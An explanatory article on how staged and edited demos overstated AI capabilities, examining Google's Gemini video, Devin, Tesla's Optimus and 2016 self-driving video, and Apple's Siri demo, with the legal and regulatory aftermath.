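# Staged and edited demos that overstate what AI can do

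## What makes an AI demo misleading rather than merely polished?

A demo is a live or recorded presentation that a company offers as showing what a product does. Technology companies use demos to launch products, attract investors and win customers, often months before outsiders can try the product. People watching an AI demo ordinarily assume that the system did the task shown, used the input on the screen, worked at the speed shown, and had no help from anyone. Many also assume that the system would do the same again if asked, although one run cannot establish that.

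Most demos are polished, and a polished demo can leave all of these beliefs true. A presenter may rehearse, or cut a long wait and give the true running time in a caption. A demo becomes misleading when the company's preparations make one of the beliefs false and viewers have no way of knowing. In a staged demo, the company arranges the conditions, without telling viewers, so that the system looks more capable than it is. An edited demo is a recording that someone has cut, sped up, re-voiced or assembled so that it differs from the actual interaction. Many demos are both, but an edited demo need not deceive anyone if the edits are clear to viewers.

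### How demos mislead

The simplest way to make a demo misleading is to film many attempts and show only the best one. A request that succeeds on one run of an AI system may fail on the next, so a single success doesn't show the system's reliability, which is how often it succeeds at a task over repeated attempts. A crew that films for long enough can get a flawless recording of a system that fails nine times in ten, and viewers who see only that recording infer that success is normal. In tests of self-driving cars, a disengagement is an event in which the car's automation switches off or a human driver takes over. A video of one drive without disengagements leaves out the ones that happened on other drives.

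Cutting out delay misleads viewers about a system's speed, and often about what it can be used for. If a system seems to answer at once, viewers conclude that it could hold a conversation or react to events as they happen. A system that takes a minute to reply may be just as accurate and still be useless for both.

A company can also show viewers one input and give the system an easier one. A prompt is the text, images or other input that a person gives an AI model, and it can contain a large part of the solution. If someone picks three telling photographs out of a busy scene and asks a pointed question about them, viewers who see only the full scene will credit the system with finding what the person picked out. The best-known case is Google's December 2023 video of Gemini, a multimodal model (one that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text and images).

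Sometimes the company replaces the whole task with a different one. In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced $21 million of funding and introduced Devin, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision). Cognition called it "the first AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer, in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, quoted the company's statement that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. In its launch post, Cognition wrote that it had tried giving Devin real Upwork jobs "and it could do those too", above a video in which Devin writes and debugs code to run a computer vision model.

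Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the video in April 2024 and compared it with the job. By Brown's account, the customer had asked how to run an existing model on a rented server, not for new code. Timestamps in Devin's chat window stretched over many hours and into the next day, while Brown did what the customer wanted in about half an hour. Tangermann, in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes Brown calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" and using the word "lie" only for the company's statement that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work. On this reading, the footage was real but the company described it falsely, and a viewer who trusted the description would infer that Devin could take a stranger's job posting and deliver what it asked for.

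A later trial suggests that this inference was far off. Answer.AI, an independent research lab, spent a month with Devin and gave it 20 tasks. Devin failed at 14, succeeded at three and gave inconclusive results on three. The sample was small and one team chose the tasks. But the researchers also reported that they could not predict which tasks would work, and that tasks much like their early successes failed, which matters for judging any demo.

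According to Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, said in May 2026 that the company had never thought of Devin as replacing humans. That fits poorly with Devin's original billing. Cognition raised $1 billion in 2026, and its blog describes a Devin that splits large tasks among copies working in parallel, along with a service for government. The 2026 product is much more capable than the one in the video, but neither that nor Wu's statement has any bearing on whether the Devin of March 2024 did the job in the Upwork posting.

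### Hidden help and the Optimus robots

Hidden help includes hints, examples, maps or human control that the system received but viewers did not see. Viewers credit the machine with whatever the helper contributed. In robot demos, a person can be responsible for most of the performance through teleoperation, which means controlling the robot from a distance.

On October 10, 2024, Tesla held an event called "We, Robot" at a film studio in Burbank, California. Its humanoid robot, Optimus, poured drinks for guests, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the crowd that the robot could babysit children, mow the lawn and fetch groceries, and might cost $20,000 to $30,000. A few days later, the Los Angeles Times carried a Bloomberg report under the title *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). In it, unnamed people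 familiar with the matter said that Tesla employees stationed elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. They also said that the robots used AI to walk without outside control.

Disclosure was patchy. A guest's video shows a bartending robot acknowledging that it was being "assisted by a human", so guests could find out by talking to the right robot, but Musk did not mention it on the webcast. TechSpot, a technology news site, noted that many attendees did not seem to feel misled and took the evening as a glimpse of the future. Gene Munster, an investor, admitted being "fooled" but still thought the event gave a view of the product's potential. Dan Ives, an analyst at the firm Wedbush, wrote that the robot was potentially much closer to reality than people had thought, a conclusion that unannounced operators would encourage.

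Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. The nearest thing to a defence came from one of the unnamed sources, who said that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks beforehand and that engineers had no time to prepare the software. That explains why Tesla used operators, but not why the webcast didn't mention them. Musk has been more forthcoming about later appearances. In October 2025, he said the movements in a martial-arts video were "AI, not tele-operated".

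At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. People online guessed that a remote operator had just taken off a headset. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the cause was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how Optimus works, but the reaction to it shows how the Burbank event influenced how people interpreted the Miami one.

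### Hard-coding, and features that are not ready

Hard-coding means programming a system for one particular route or task instead of giving it a general ability. A hard-coded demo may be entirely real, with no operator and no cuts, and still mislead viewers who assume that the system could handle another street or kitchen equally well. Viewers can rarely tell from a recording, because a system built for one route may look identical on that route to a system that can drive anywhere. This problem is part of the dispute over Tesla's October 2016 self-driving video. Viewers of that video also had to judge whether the car was driving itself or using driver assistance, which is software that steers, brakes or changes speed while a human driver remains responsible.

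The most drastic method is to present a feature as working when nobody has built it, so viewers mistake a plan for a product. Critics accused Apple of this over Siri, its voice assistant. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple showed a new Siri that could use personal information to answer questions such as when the user's mother's flight would land. An iPhone 16 advertisement that autumn showed the actor Bella Ramsey asking Siri for the name of someone Ramsey had met at a restaurant a month earlier. In March 2025, Apple delayed the features and withdrew the advertisement.

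John Gruber, a writer long on good terms with Apple, pointed out that the company had not shown these features to journalists in person, not even in a scripted demo run by its own staff on prepared devices. He called the presentation "a concept video" and "vaporware", the industry's word for products that exist only in announcements. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" in autumn 2024.

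Apple denies that it faked anything. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*, Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had filmed "real working software". Greg Joswiak, the head of marketing, added that the software worked as shown but made too many errors. In Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025), Federighi said Apple had a first version running before the conference and expected to release it by December 2024, or by the following spring at the latest. He said Apple moved to a second design after months of work failed to bring the first up to standard.

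If that account is right, the Siri demo showed a success and left out the failures, but it did not show an unbuilt feature. How serious the omission was then depends on the feature's success rate, which Apple has not published. 9to5Mac asked how many takes the company needed to film a good response, and observed that a feature with a low enough success rate effectively does not work.

Customers sued, and Gioino's *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver* (2026) reported in May 2026 that Apple had agreed to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval in July. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers US buyers of any iPhone 16 model, the iPhone 15 Pro or the 15 Pro Max between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. They stand to get $25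 per device, with a maximum of $95. The order expressly makes no finding on the merits, so it doesn't prove that the demo was deceptive. Buyers have until December 21, 2026 to claim, according to AARP (2026). MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026) lists the final approval hearing for February 24, 2027. Separate suits by investors continue, as the legal news service Law360 noted.

The new Siri reached the public on September 14, 2026 as part of iOS 27 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Gizmodo described it as a beta, in English only at first, that could access a user's calendar and emails with permission. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it and that early testers found it could answer complex questions. Apple did ship an assistant of the kind it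 had shown, 27 months after the demo, but the software of June 2024 was a different system, so the later release is little evidence of how well the earlier one worked.

### The sandpaper case

Apple's defence is that the software could do what viewers saw. Under US advertising law that is not always enough, a point the Supreme Court settled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (Warren, 1965). Colgate-Palmolive and its advertising agency had made three television commercials for a shaving cream named Rapid Shave. An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturizing power, someone spread it on what looked like tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean. The surface was actually plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could shave real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. The prop had a practical excuse, since real sandpaper would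 have looked like plain coloured paper on the television of the day.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a statutory ban on deceptive commercial practices, objected to the false soaking time and the hidden prop. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the companies had stopped contesting the soaking time, so only the prop was at issue. The Court accepted that the commercials had made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that someone had confirmed this by experiment, and that viewers were now seeing that experiment. It assumed for the sake of argument that the first two were true. The third was false, and the Court held that this alone made the commercials deceptive.

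Colgate had argued that buyers care whether a product performs, not how an advertiser films it. Warren replied that a seller who invents a higher "original" price deceives customers even if the goods are worth what they pay, as does a seller who makes up a testimonial for a good product. Both give buyers a false reason to buy. The Rapid Shave commercials did the same by telling viewers they had seen proof of Colgate's claim and did not have to take the company's word for it. When the companies also complained that some products cannot be demonstrated honestly on television, Warren replied that television was then the wrong medium for that kind of commercial.

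Under the Court's ruling, an advertiser may film actors happily eating mashed potato in place of ice cream, because the commercial doesn't use the potato as evidence of what the ice cream is like. The same potato becomes deceptive if the commercial invites viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture by looking at it. An openly labelled concept video is not deceptive, because the company says it is showing something it hopes to build, and viewers learn about its intentions rather than its abilities. Gruber's description of Apple's Siri presentation as a concept video was an insult because Apple had not labelled it as one.

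The plexiglass ruling applies to AI demos only by analogy, and the analogy fits some of the three cases better than others. The operators behind Optimus closely resemble the plexiglass because they stood in, undisclosed, for the thing on show, and it would not help Tesla if the robot later learned to pour drinks unaided. But the ruling concerns facts that would sway a buyer, and nobody could buy an Optimus in October 2024. The phones in the Siri demo were on sale, but if Apple filmed real software, viewers saw what they thought they were seeing, so the complaint has to be about what the phones would do and when. The weak point in the Devin demo is the caption, which an ordinary rule against false statements would cover without the plexiglass ruling.

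### Demos as a form of AI washing

False captions and staged footage are forms of AI washing, which means making misleading claims about a company's use of AI or about what its AI can do. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, models the idea on greenwashing, or exaggerating a company's environmental virtues, and sorts AI washing into six types. A company may claim to use AI where there is none, for instance by relabelling a fixed set of rules as "AI-powered". It may overstate a system's autonomy or ability, use fashionable terms without technical detail, or add a basic model that doesn't change the results. It may leave out limitations, such as its reliance on people to check the output by hand. Or it may publish ethical pledges without a policy or audits to support them.

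Elsayed built this list from earlier scholarship and did not measure how common each type is. A company can commit most of them in words alone, such as in a press release or funding pitch, though one type involves adding a basic model to the product. Staged demos fall mostly under overstated autonomy and omitted limitations. Elsayed's example of overstated autonomy, a service advertised as fully autonomous that has humans in the loop, would describe the Burbank bartenders well. Elsayed also argues that AI washing thrives because outsiders find technical claims hard to verify. A sceptical reader knows that a written claim is still unchecked, but people who have watched a demo tend to think they have already checked it.

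## How was Google's Gemini video made, and what did it hide?

On December 6, 2023, Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and posted a six-minute video called "Hands-on with Gemini: Interacting with multimodal AI". Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared the video and said the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action". About a million people watched it within a day.

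The left side of the screen shows a person's hands drawing and moving things on a table. Gemini's replies appear on the right, and a synthetic voice reads them out between the person's questions. Boing Boing's *Watch Google's Gemini AI show off its capabilities in mind-blowing demo* (2023) described the scenes before anyone had questioned them. The person draws a squiggle that turns into a duck, and Gemini comments as the lines appear. The person then shows it a blue rubber duck and asks whether it would float. Gemini is unsure what the toy is made of until the person squeezes it and it squeaks. With a world map on the table, Gemini proposes a guessing game. The person crumples the map into a ball, hides it under one of three cups and shuffles them, and Gemini picks the right cup. The article concluded that Gemini would overtake ChatGPT if the public version were really this powerful.

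The next day, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported that Google had filmed the footage first and then generated the replies by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Google confirmed this to the BBC. Gemini was therefore not responding to video or speech. According to Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*, the model was Gemini Ultra, the largest version, which Google had not yet released.

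### The prompts Google typed

Google had published much of this itself on the day of the launch, in a developer blog post by Alexander Chen, one of its creative directors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) gives the stills, typed prompts and replies for several of the scenes, so anyone can compare them with the video.

In one scene, a hand silently makes a few gestures and Gemini quickly announces that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. Chen's post begins with each gesture as a separate still image. Gemini correctly described the open hand, but took the fist for "a person knocking on a wooden door" and read the two fingers as the number two. It named the game only after Google showed it all three gestures together and typed "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." A person had already worked out that the gestures belonged together and were part of a game. Naming the game from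 there is still an achievement for a model, but a much smaller one than viewers thought they saw.

The planets scene also leaves out part of the prompt. The person lays down sticky notes with drawings of the sun, Saturn and Earth and asks if the order is correct. The typed prompt continued, "Consider the distance from the sun and explain your reasoning." Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch wondered whether Gemini had got the answer wrong without that cue. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and co-lead of Gemini, then posted a clip in which Gemini answered correctly without it. But as Coldewey noted in an update, Google had told Gemini at the start of that session that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects in the picture, so it still had some help.

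The cup game needed the most preparation. Google told Gemini that there were three cups in positions 1, 2 and 3, and wrote the ball's starting position as "empty, empty, ball". It then gave two worked examples, pairing stills of hands swapping cups 2 and 3 with "empty, ball, empty", and stills of hands swapping cups 1 and 2 with "ball, empty, empty". For the third swap, Google supplied only the stills, and Gemini correctly identified the cups (1 and 3) and the ball's new position. Gemini did not have to see the ball go under a cup, notice when a swap began or follow anything in motion.

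Even this success is weaker than it looks, because three cups allow only three different swaps and the examples had used two of them. The ball also moved every time. Chen acknowledged that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" and that it seemed to make mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. That swap should be the easiest for a system that tracks the ball, because the ball stays where it is. Chen did not say how often Gemini failed, so readers can't tell from the post how reliable it was.

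In the map scene, the person asks Gemini to "come up with a game idea" and Gemini suggests guessing countries. In Chen's post, Google supplies the idea and the rules in its prompt. Google told Gemini to think of a country and give a clue that fitted only that country, and explained that the person would then point at a map. It also included a sample round about Greenland, with a wrong guess and a right one. Gemini wrote a clue about kangaroos and koalas, and recognised from stills that a finger was pointing first at Brazil, the wrong answer, and then at Australia, the right one. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* called this impressive but said that Gemini had not invented the game.

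Chen's post doesn't explain the duck scenes, so Coldewey had begun to doubt them altogether. The BBC found out how Google made the one with the rubber duck. Google showed Gemini a still of the toy and asked what it was made of, then typed that it squeaked when squeezed, without playing Gemini the sound. Models of the day could at least recognise the drawing. DailyAI's *Did Google cheat with the impressive Gemini demo video?* (2023) reproduced a test by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-4 identified the duck from a picture.

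### Did the voiceover match the prompts?

Reporters disagreed about whether the voiceover in the video read out the typed prompts. The BBC wrote that it came directly from them, and a Google spokesperson quoted by DailyAI called the spoken lines "real excerpts from the actual prompts". Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* said Gemini received different prompts from those in the video, and 9to5Google found that the published prompts were "all worded differently".

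Comparing the spoken lines with the typed prompts favours the second view. The planets question is nearly an excerpt, since the speaker asks the first half of the prompt and omits the cue, but the question about two toy cars was reworded. The speaker asks, "Based on their design, which of these would go faster?", while the typed prompt was "Which of these cars is more aerodynamic?", with a request for specific visual details. The typed prompt therefore specifies which property Gemini should look for. In the map scene, the speaker asks for an idea that the typed prompt supplies. In rock, paper, scissors, the speaker says nothing, although the typed prompt included a question and a hint.

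Chen's post covers only "some of the prompting approaches" behind the video, so Google may have used other prompts that were closer to the voiceover. But in the prompts it chose to publish, each of these differences makes Gemini's task look harder than it was.

### What Google disclosed, and where

The video did include disclosures. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes the opening text, in which Google said it had been testing Gemini by "showing it a series of images". The law firm Kelley Drye recorded the others. A line at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout", and the YouTube description added that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", latency being the delay before a reply. Viewers had to click "more" to see that note, which was next to the link to Chen's post.

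Viewers could learn about the cuts from the video itself and about the missing delays with one click, but they needed a second click to learn that someone had typed the prompts and given hints. The phrase "a series of images" was accurate, but few people would have taken it to mean a handful of stills when moving footage and a spoken conversation followed it. Pixel Envy concluded that, on the most literal reading, Google had not lied, but that it had not been fully honest either.

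### "Completely real"

Olson objected that the video suggested a person could have "a smooth voice conversation with Gemini" as it watched the world and responded. Olson (2023), in *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, called the video "a feat in spin" by a company still chasing its rival. Coldewey called it "faked" and kept the word after a Google spokesperson asked for a change. He wrote that nobody would have minded if Google had opened the video by describing it as a stylised representation of the tests. He objected that Google had instead called it "hands-on" and said that it showed "our favorite interactions", which told viewers that those interactions had taken place. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) relays press reports of criticism from Google employees, including one who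 thought the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easily Gemini produced impressive results.

Google did not apologise. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reported that Hsiao, who ran Google Assistant and the Bard chatbot, told a conference on December 11 that the video was "completely real", as were all the prompts and responses, and that Google had disclosed the shortening. Vinyals also wrote that the prompts and outputs were real, but added that the video illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it to inspire developers. Morphy, in *Outcry ensues after Google edits Gemini AI demo video*, quotes a company statement to CNBC that called the video "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities". That description is hard to reconcile with Hsiao's account, because a video that illustrates a possible experience isn't a record of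 an actual one.

Coldewey accepted that Gemini did appear to have produced the responses, but two phrases in the video are missing from the outputs that Chen published. Gemini says "I know what you're doing!" before naming rock, paper, scissors, and its clue for Australia mentions the Great Barrier Reef. Shortening the outputs could not have added these phrases, but they may come from other runs, so they don't prove that anyone rewrote the responses.

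More importantly, the defence would fail even if every output were word for word. If a television producer dubs harder questions into a recorded interview, the answers are still genuine, but the audience gets the wrong idea of how well the guest handled the questions. Similarly, "The correct order is Sun, Earth, Saturn" is an easier answer to give if someone has just mentioned distance from the sun. Hsiao and Vinyals were answering the charge that Google had made up Gemini's replies, but Olson and Coldewey were objecting to the conversation shown around those replies. Viewers thought they were watching the test itself, as they did with Colgate-Palmolive's sandpaper ad.

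A reader commenting at Tom's Hardware made a better case for Google, arguing that it had only left out the steps that turn speech into text and video into stills, and that the reasoning shown was still Gemini's. The argument has some merit, since Google's own benchmark tests of Gemini's video understanding also used stills, 16 from each clip. But those stills were equally spaced, whereas people selected the stills for the demo and wrote hints to go with them. Much of what Gemini seemed to do in the video was decide which moments mattered and what the person wanted. The delays also mattered. Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023) observed that in the clip Vinyals posted, Gemini took four to five seconds to answer a typed question about one still image.

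### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, which polices US advertising on the industry's behalf, later opened an inquiry as part of its routine monitoring. It asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) announced on September 12 that Google had agreed to unlist the video, which kept it out of search results, and not to post it on other channels. The video stayed up alongside the blog post explaining how Google had made it.

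The division did not review the claims on their merits, so it never found that the video was misleading. For compliance purposes it treats the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them. Google said it was "pleased to accept" the resolution. Kelley Drye reported that the division was not concerned that people who saw the video together with the post would be misled. That fits Coldewey's remark about labelling, though by then the video had circulated without the post for nine months.

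### Live voice and video

In May 2024, at its I/O developer conference, Google first showed Gemini holding a live conversation about what a camera saw. The prototype was called Project Astra, and Android Central's *My only Google I/O excitement was a two-second glimpse* quotes the video's label, "captured in a single take, in real time". Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page says the same of a series of clips and names the devices, a Pixel phone and a pair of prototype glasses. A single take rules out the cuts and dubbing of the Gemini video, though Google could still have filmed several takes and chosen the best. Google also ran Astra live at the conference. In Google's blog post *I tried 8 of our newest AI products and updates*, the writer describes putting bread and fruit under an overhead camera while Astra made up alliterative sentences about them.

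The Astra page also suggests that the 2023 video left out more than routine steps. Google DeepMind wrote there that getting response times down to a conversational level was "a difficult engineering challenge". Its engineers had worked on encoding video frames continuously, merging them with speech into a single timeline and storing the result for quick recall. The 2023 video had presented Gemini as if that work were already done.

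Customers got the voice feature before the camera feature. Hsiao (2024), in *Gemini makes your mobile device a powerful AI assistant*, announced on August 13, 2024 that Gemini Live, a spoken conversation that users can interrupt, was rolling out in English to paying subscribers with Android phones. In March 2025, 15 months after the video, Google began letting some users talk to Gemini about whatever their phone's camera was pointing at. Sheth (2025), in *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, announced on April 7 that this was available to everyone using the Gemini app on a Pixel 9 or Samsung Galaxy S25. Later that month Google started offering it free to all Android users of the app, and in May Google's *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful* announced that it was free on iPhones as well. By then Google had replaced the models of December 2023 with newer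 ones. In August 2025, Google added a feature, described in *Gemini Live*, that highlights objects in the camera's view, such as the tool a user should pick up from a toolbox.

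## How was Tesla's 2016 self-driving video made, and what followed?

Tesla released no account of how it made its October 2016 self-driving video, and more than six years passed before an employee's sworn testimony on the subject became public. Google, by contrast, published its typed prompts for the Gemini video on the day the video came out.

The video ran for nearly four minutes. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, describes a Tesla driving flawlessly through side streets, along a highway and around a parking lot, while a man in the driver's seat never takes the wheel. The opening caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," and added that he was doing nothing and that the car was driving itself. Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all) thru urban streets".

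Tesla had just announced that its new cars were shipping with hardware that would enable full self-driving, and it titled the video "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Teslas". Autopilot, the software that customers could use, only assisted drivers.

### What the engineer testified

In 2021 The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Tesla had mapped the route beforehand and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed this in a July 2022 deposition (sworn testimony outside the courtroom). He was testifying in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018 with Autopilot engaged. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, in a story Claims Journal published as *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer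 Testifies*. Elluswamy was an engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016 and, according to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, sat in the back seat during filming.

Tesla chose a route from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto and mapped it in 3D. According to The Verge Today's *Tesla staged Autopilot demo video, says director of software*, the car then drove with what Elluswamy called "additional premapped information", while customers' cars relied on their cameras and sensors. Such a map can give a car the positions of lanes and junctions before its cameras detect them, so the car has less to work out. The map was hidden help, and because it covered one predetermined route, the demo also involved hard-coding.

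The video doesn't show the problems Tesla had while making it. Drivers took over during test runs, and Tesla needed several takes to get a run without human intervention. When the team tried to show the Model X parking itself with nobody at the wheel, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot.

The video also shows the car stopping at red lights and moving off at green ones. Elluswamy testified that the Autopilot available to customers had "no traffic-light-handling capability". He could not recall whether the car or the person in the driver's seat had controlled the acceleration and braking. If the person used the pedals at all, the caption was false even for the drive shown. Otherwise, it was true of that drive, and viewers were wrong only about how much help the car needed and how often it failed.

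### Musk's emails and the company's defence

Musk was closely involved in making the video. Bloomberg's reporters saw internal emails from October 2016, and Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reported that he had dictated the opening caption. About a week before the announcement, he emailed the Autopilot team after 2 a.m. to stress the importance of the demonstration drive. In one email, quoted by The Verge Today, he wrote that "since this is a demo, it is fine to hardcode some of it", and that engineers would replace the shortcuts with production code in a later software update. He also wrote that he would present the demo as something a Tesla "*will* be able to do", not something it could do on delivery.

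This email suggests that Musk meant to advertise a future ability, which makes it some of the best evidence in Tesla's favour. But it also shows that he understood the difference between "will" and "can" and then gave the public a caption and a tweet in the present tense, so it is some of the most damaging evidence too. Readers had no reason to take "The car is driving itself" as a forecast.

Elluswamy's defence was close to the one Google later gave for Gemini. He testified that the video was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. Asked whether it showed how Autopilot performed in a production car at the time, he answered, "It does not." The video's title partly supports this defence because it refers to hardware, and Tesla sold a "Full Self-Driving Capability" option as a promise of future software. But a successful run on one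 mapped route, after several failures, is weak evidence that Tesla could build a car to drive itself on roads it had not mapped. Viewers could not judge that evidence because they did not know about the map or the failures. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer for Huang's wife, called it "obviously misleading" to show the video with no disclaimer.

### How likely was a clean run?

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements every year. Tesla's report for 2016 gives a rough idea of how unusual the filmed drive may have been. BloombergNEF reported that four Tesla cars drove 550 autonomous miles in October and November, with 182 disengagements and no accidents. Electrek reported 168 disengagements and worked out from the vehicle identification numbers that all the cars were Model X, the model in the video.

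Harris, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, found that all but a handful of the disengagements happened over a single long weekend in October, "possibly" during the filming of a promotional video. Consumer Watchdog's *In The Self Driving Car Race, Waymo Looks To Be Way Out* states more definitely that 96% of the miles were driven on three rainy October days, and that Tesla was driving mainly to film advertising footage. Elluswamy's description of drivers taking over during test runs is consistent with both accounts, but it does not prove that those runs are the ones in the report.

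A total of 182 disengagements in 550 miles is 0.33 per mile, or about one every three miles. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−0.33*d*). A ten-mile drive would then have 3.3 disengagements on average, and the chance of having none would be about 3.7%, or one drive in 27.

Ten miles is an assumption, since the accounts of Elluswamy's testimony give the route's two ends but not its length. The estimate depends heavily on that length. At five miles, about one drive in five would be clean, and at 15 miles only about one in 140. Using Electrek's lower count has a smaller effect, changing the ten-mile figure to about one in 21.

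Tesla drove about 528 miles over the three October days, enough for 53 drives of ten miles. At a rate of one in 27, about two of those drives would pass without a disengagement. Tesla may have driven many of those miles elsewhere, so this is not an estimate of how many takes it filmed. But it shows that a crew could expect to film a drive without a disengagement within three days, even if the driver usually had to take over every three miles.

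The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Disengagements probably cluster at difficult junctions and in heavy rain, and engineers may fix a problem between runs. If some drives were much easier than others, more than one in 27 would be completed without a disengagement, even with the same average rate. Drivers also differ in how soon they take over, and California set no standard for when they should.

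For the same reason, the figures are a poor way to compare companies. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, reported 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles in 2016, against Tesla's 330. But Harris explains that Waymo left out many thousands of cases in which a driver took the wheel but a later simulation showed that the car would have done nothing unsafe. Tesla also told the state that it tested in simulation, on tracks and on roads elsewhere.

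### The video in the crash lawsuits

The Huang case came closest to bringing the making of the video before a jury. In April 2023, after lawyers had argued that recordings of Musk praising Autopilot's safety could be deepfakes, Judge Evette Pennypacker ordered him to give a three-hour deposition. Fortune (2023) reported that the family's lawyers might ask him to authenticate the 2016 video. Tesla settled for an undisclosed sum just before trial, so no jury decided whether the video had misled Huang. Federal investigators had concluded that Huang's distraction and Autopilot's limitations probably caused the crash.

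Tesla then won an appeal in Florida. Jeremy Banner died when his Model 3, with Autopilot engaged, went under the trailer of a truck crossing the highway. A trial judge allowed his estate to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, partly on the ground that Tesla had misrepresented its technology in advertising. A state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. Kuntz (2025) wrote for the court in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* that Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only if it is as grave as criminal manslaughter. The evidence did not show that Tesla knew, or should have known, that its features were likely to kill or badly injure people. The features met industry standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing them.

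Kuntz never mentioned the video. The court decided only that Tesla's conduct did not meet a very high legal standard, so the ruling does not clear the company's advertising of being misleading. Banner had also declined to buy the Full Self-Driving option, which makes it harder to argue that he thought his car could do what the video showed.

The video came up in the case over the death of Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. When he bent down to pick up his phone, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had accelerated past the speed limit on a road where Tesla's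 instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot. In three months, the system had locked him out 23 times for inattention, but each time he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom of the federal court in Miami let the claim for punitive damages go to trial and mentioned the "Paint It, Black" video in her opinion. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) quotes her as writing that "a reasonable jury could find that Tesla acted in reckless disregard". The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, identified Tesla's marketing as part of the evidence behind that decision. But according to another law firm, Hanson Bridgett, the court also called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

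In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Electrek, 2026). Jurors did not have to explain which evidence persuaded them, and they had plenty of evidence besides the marketing, including how easily McGee could get round the lockouts. The video was part of the judge's reasoning before the trial, but the verdict does not show whether it influenced the jury or McGee.

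Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing that the plaintiffs' lawyers had misled the jury by bringing up Musk (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). It also relied on the Banner ruling to argue that Florida law ruled out punitive damages altogether (Tesla, 2025). Bloom denied the request, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

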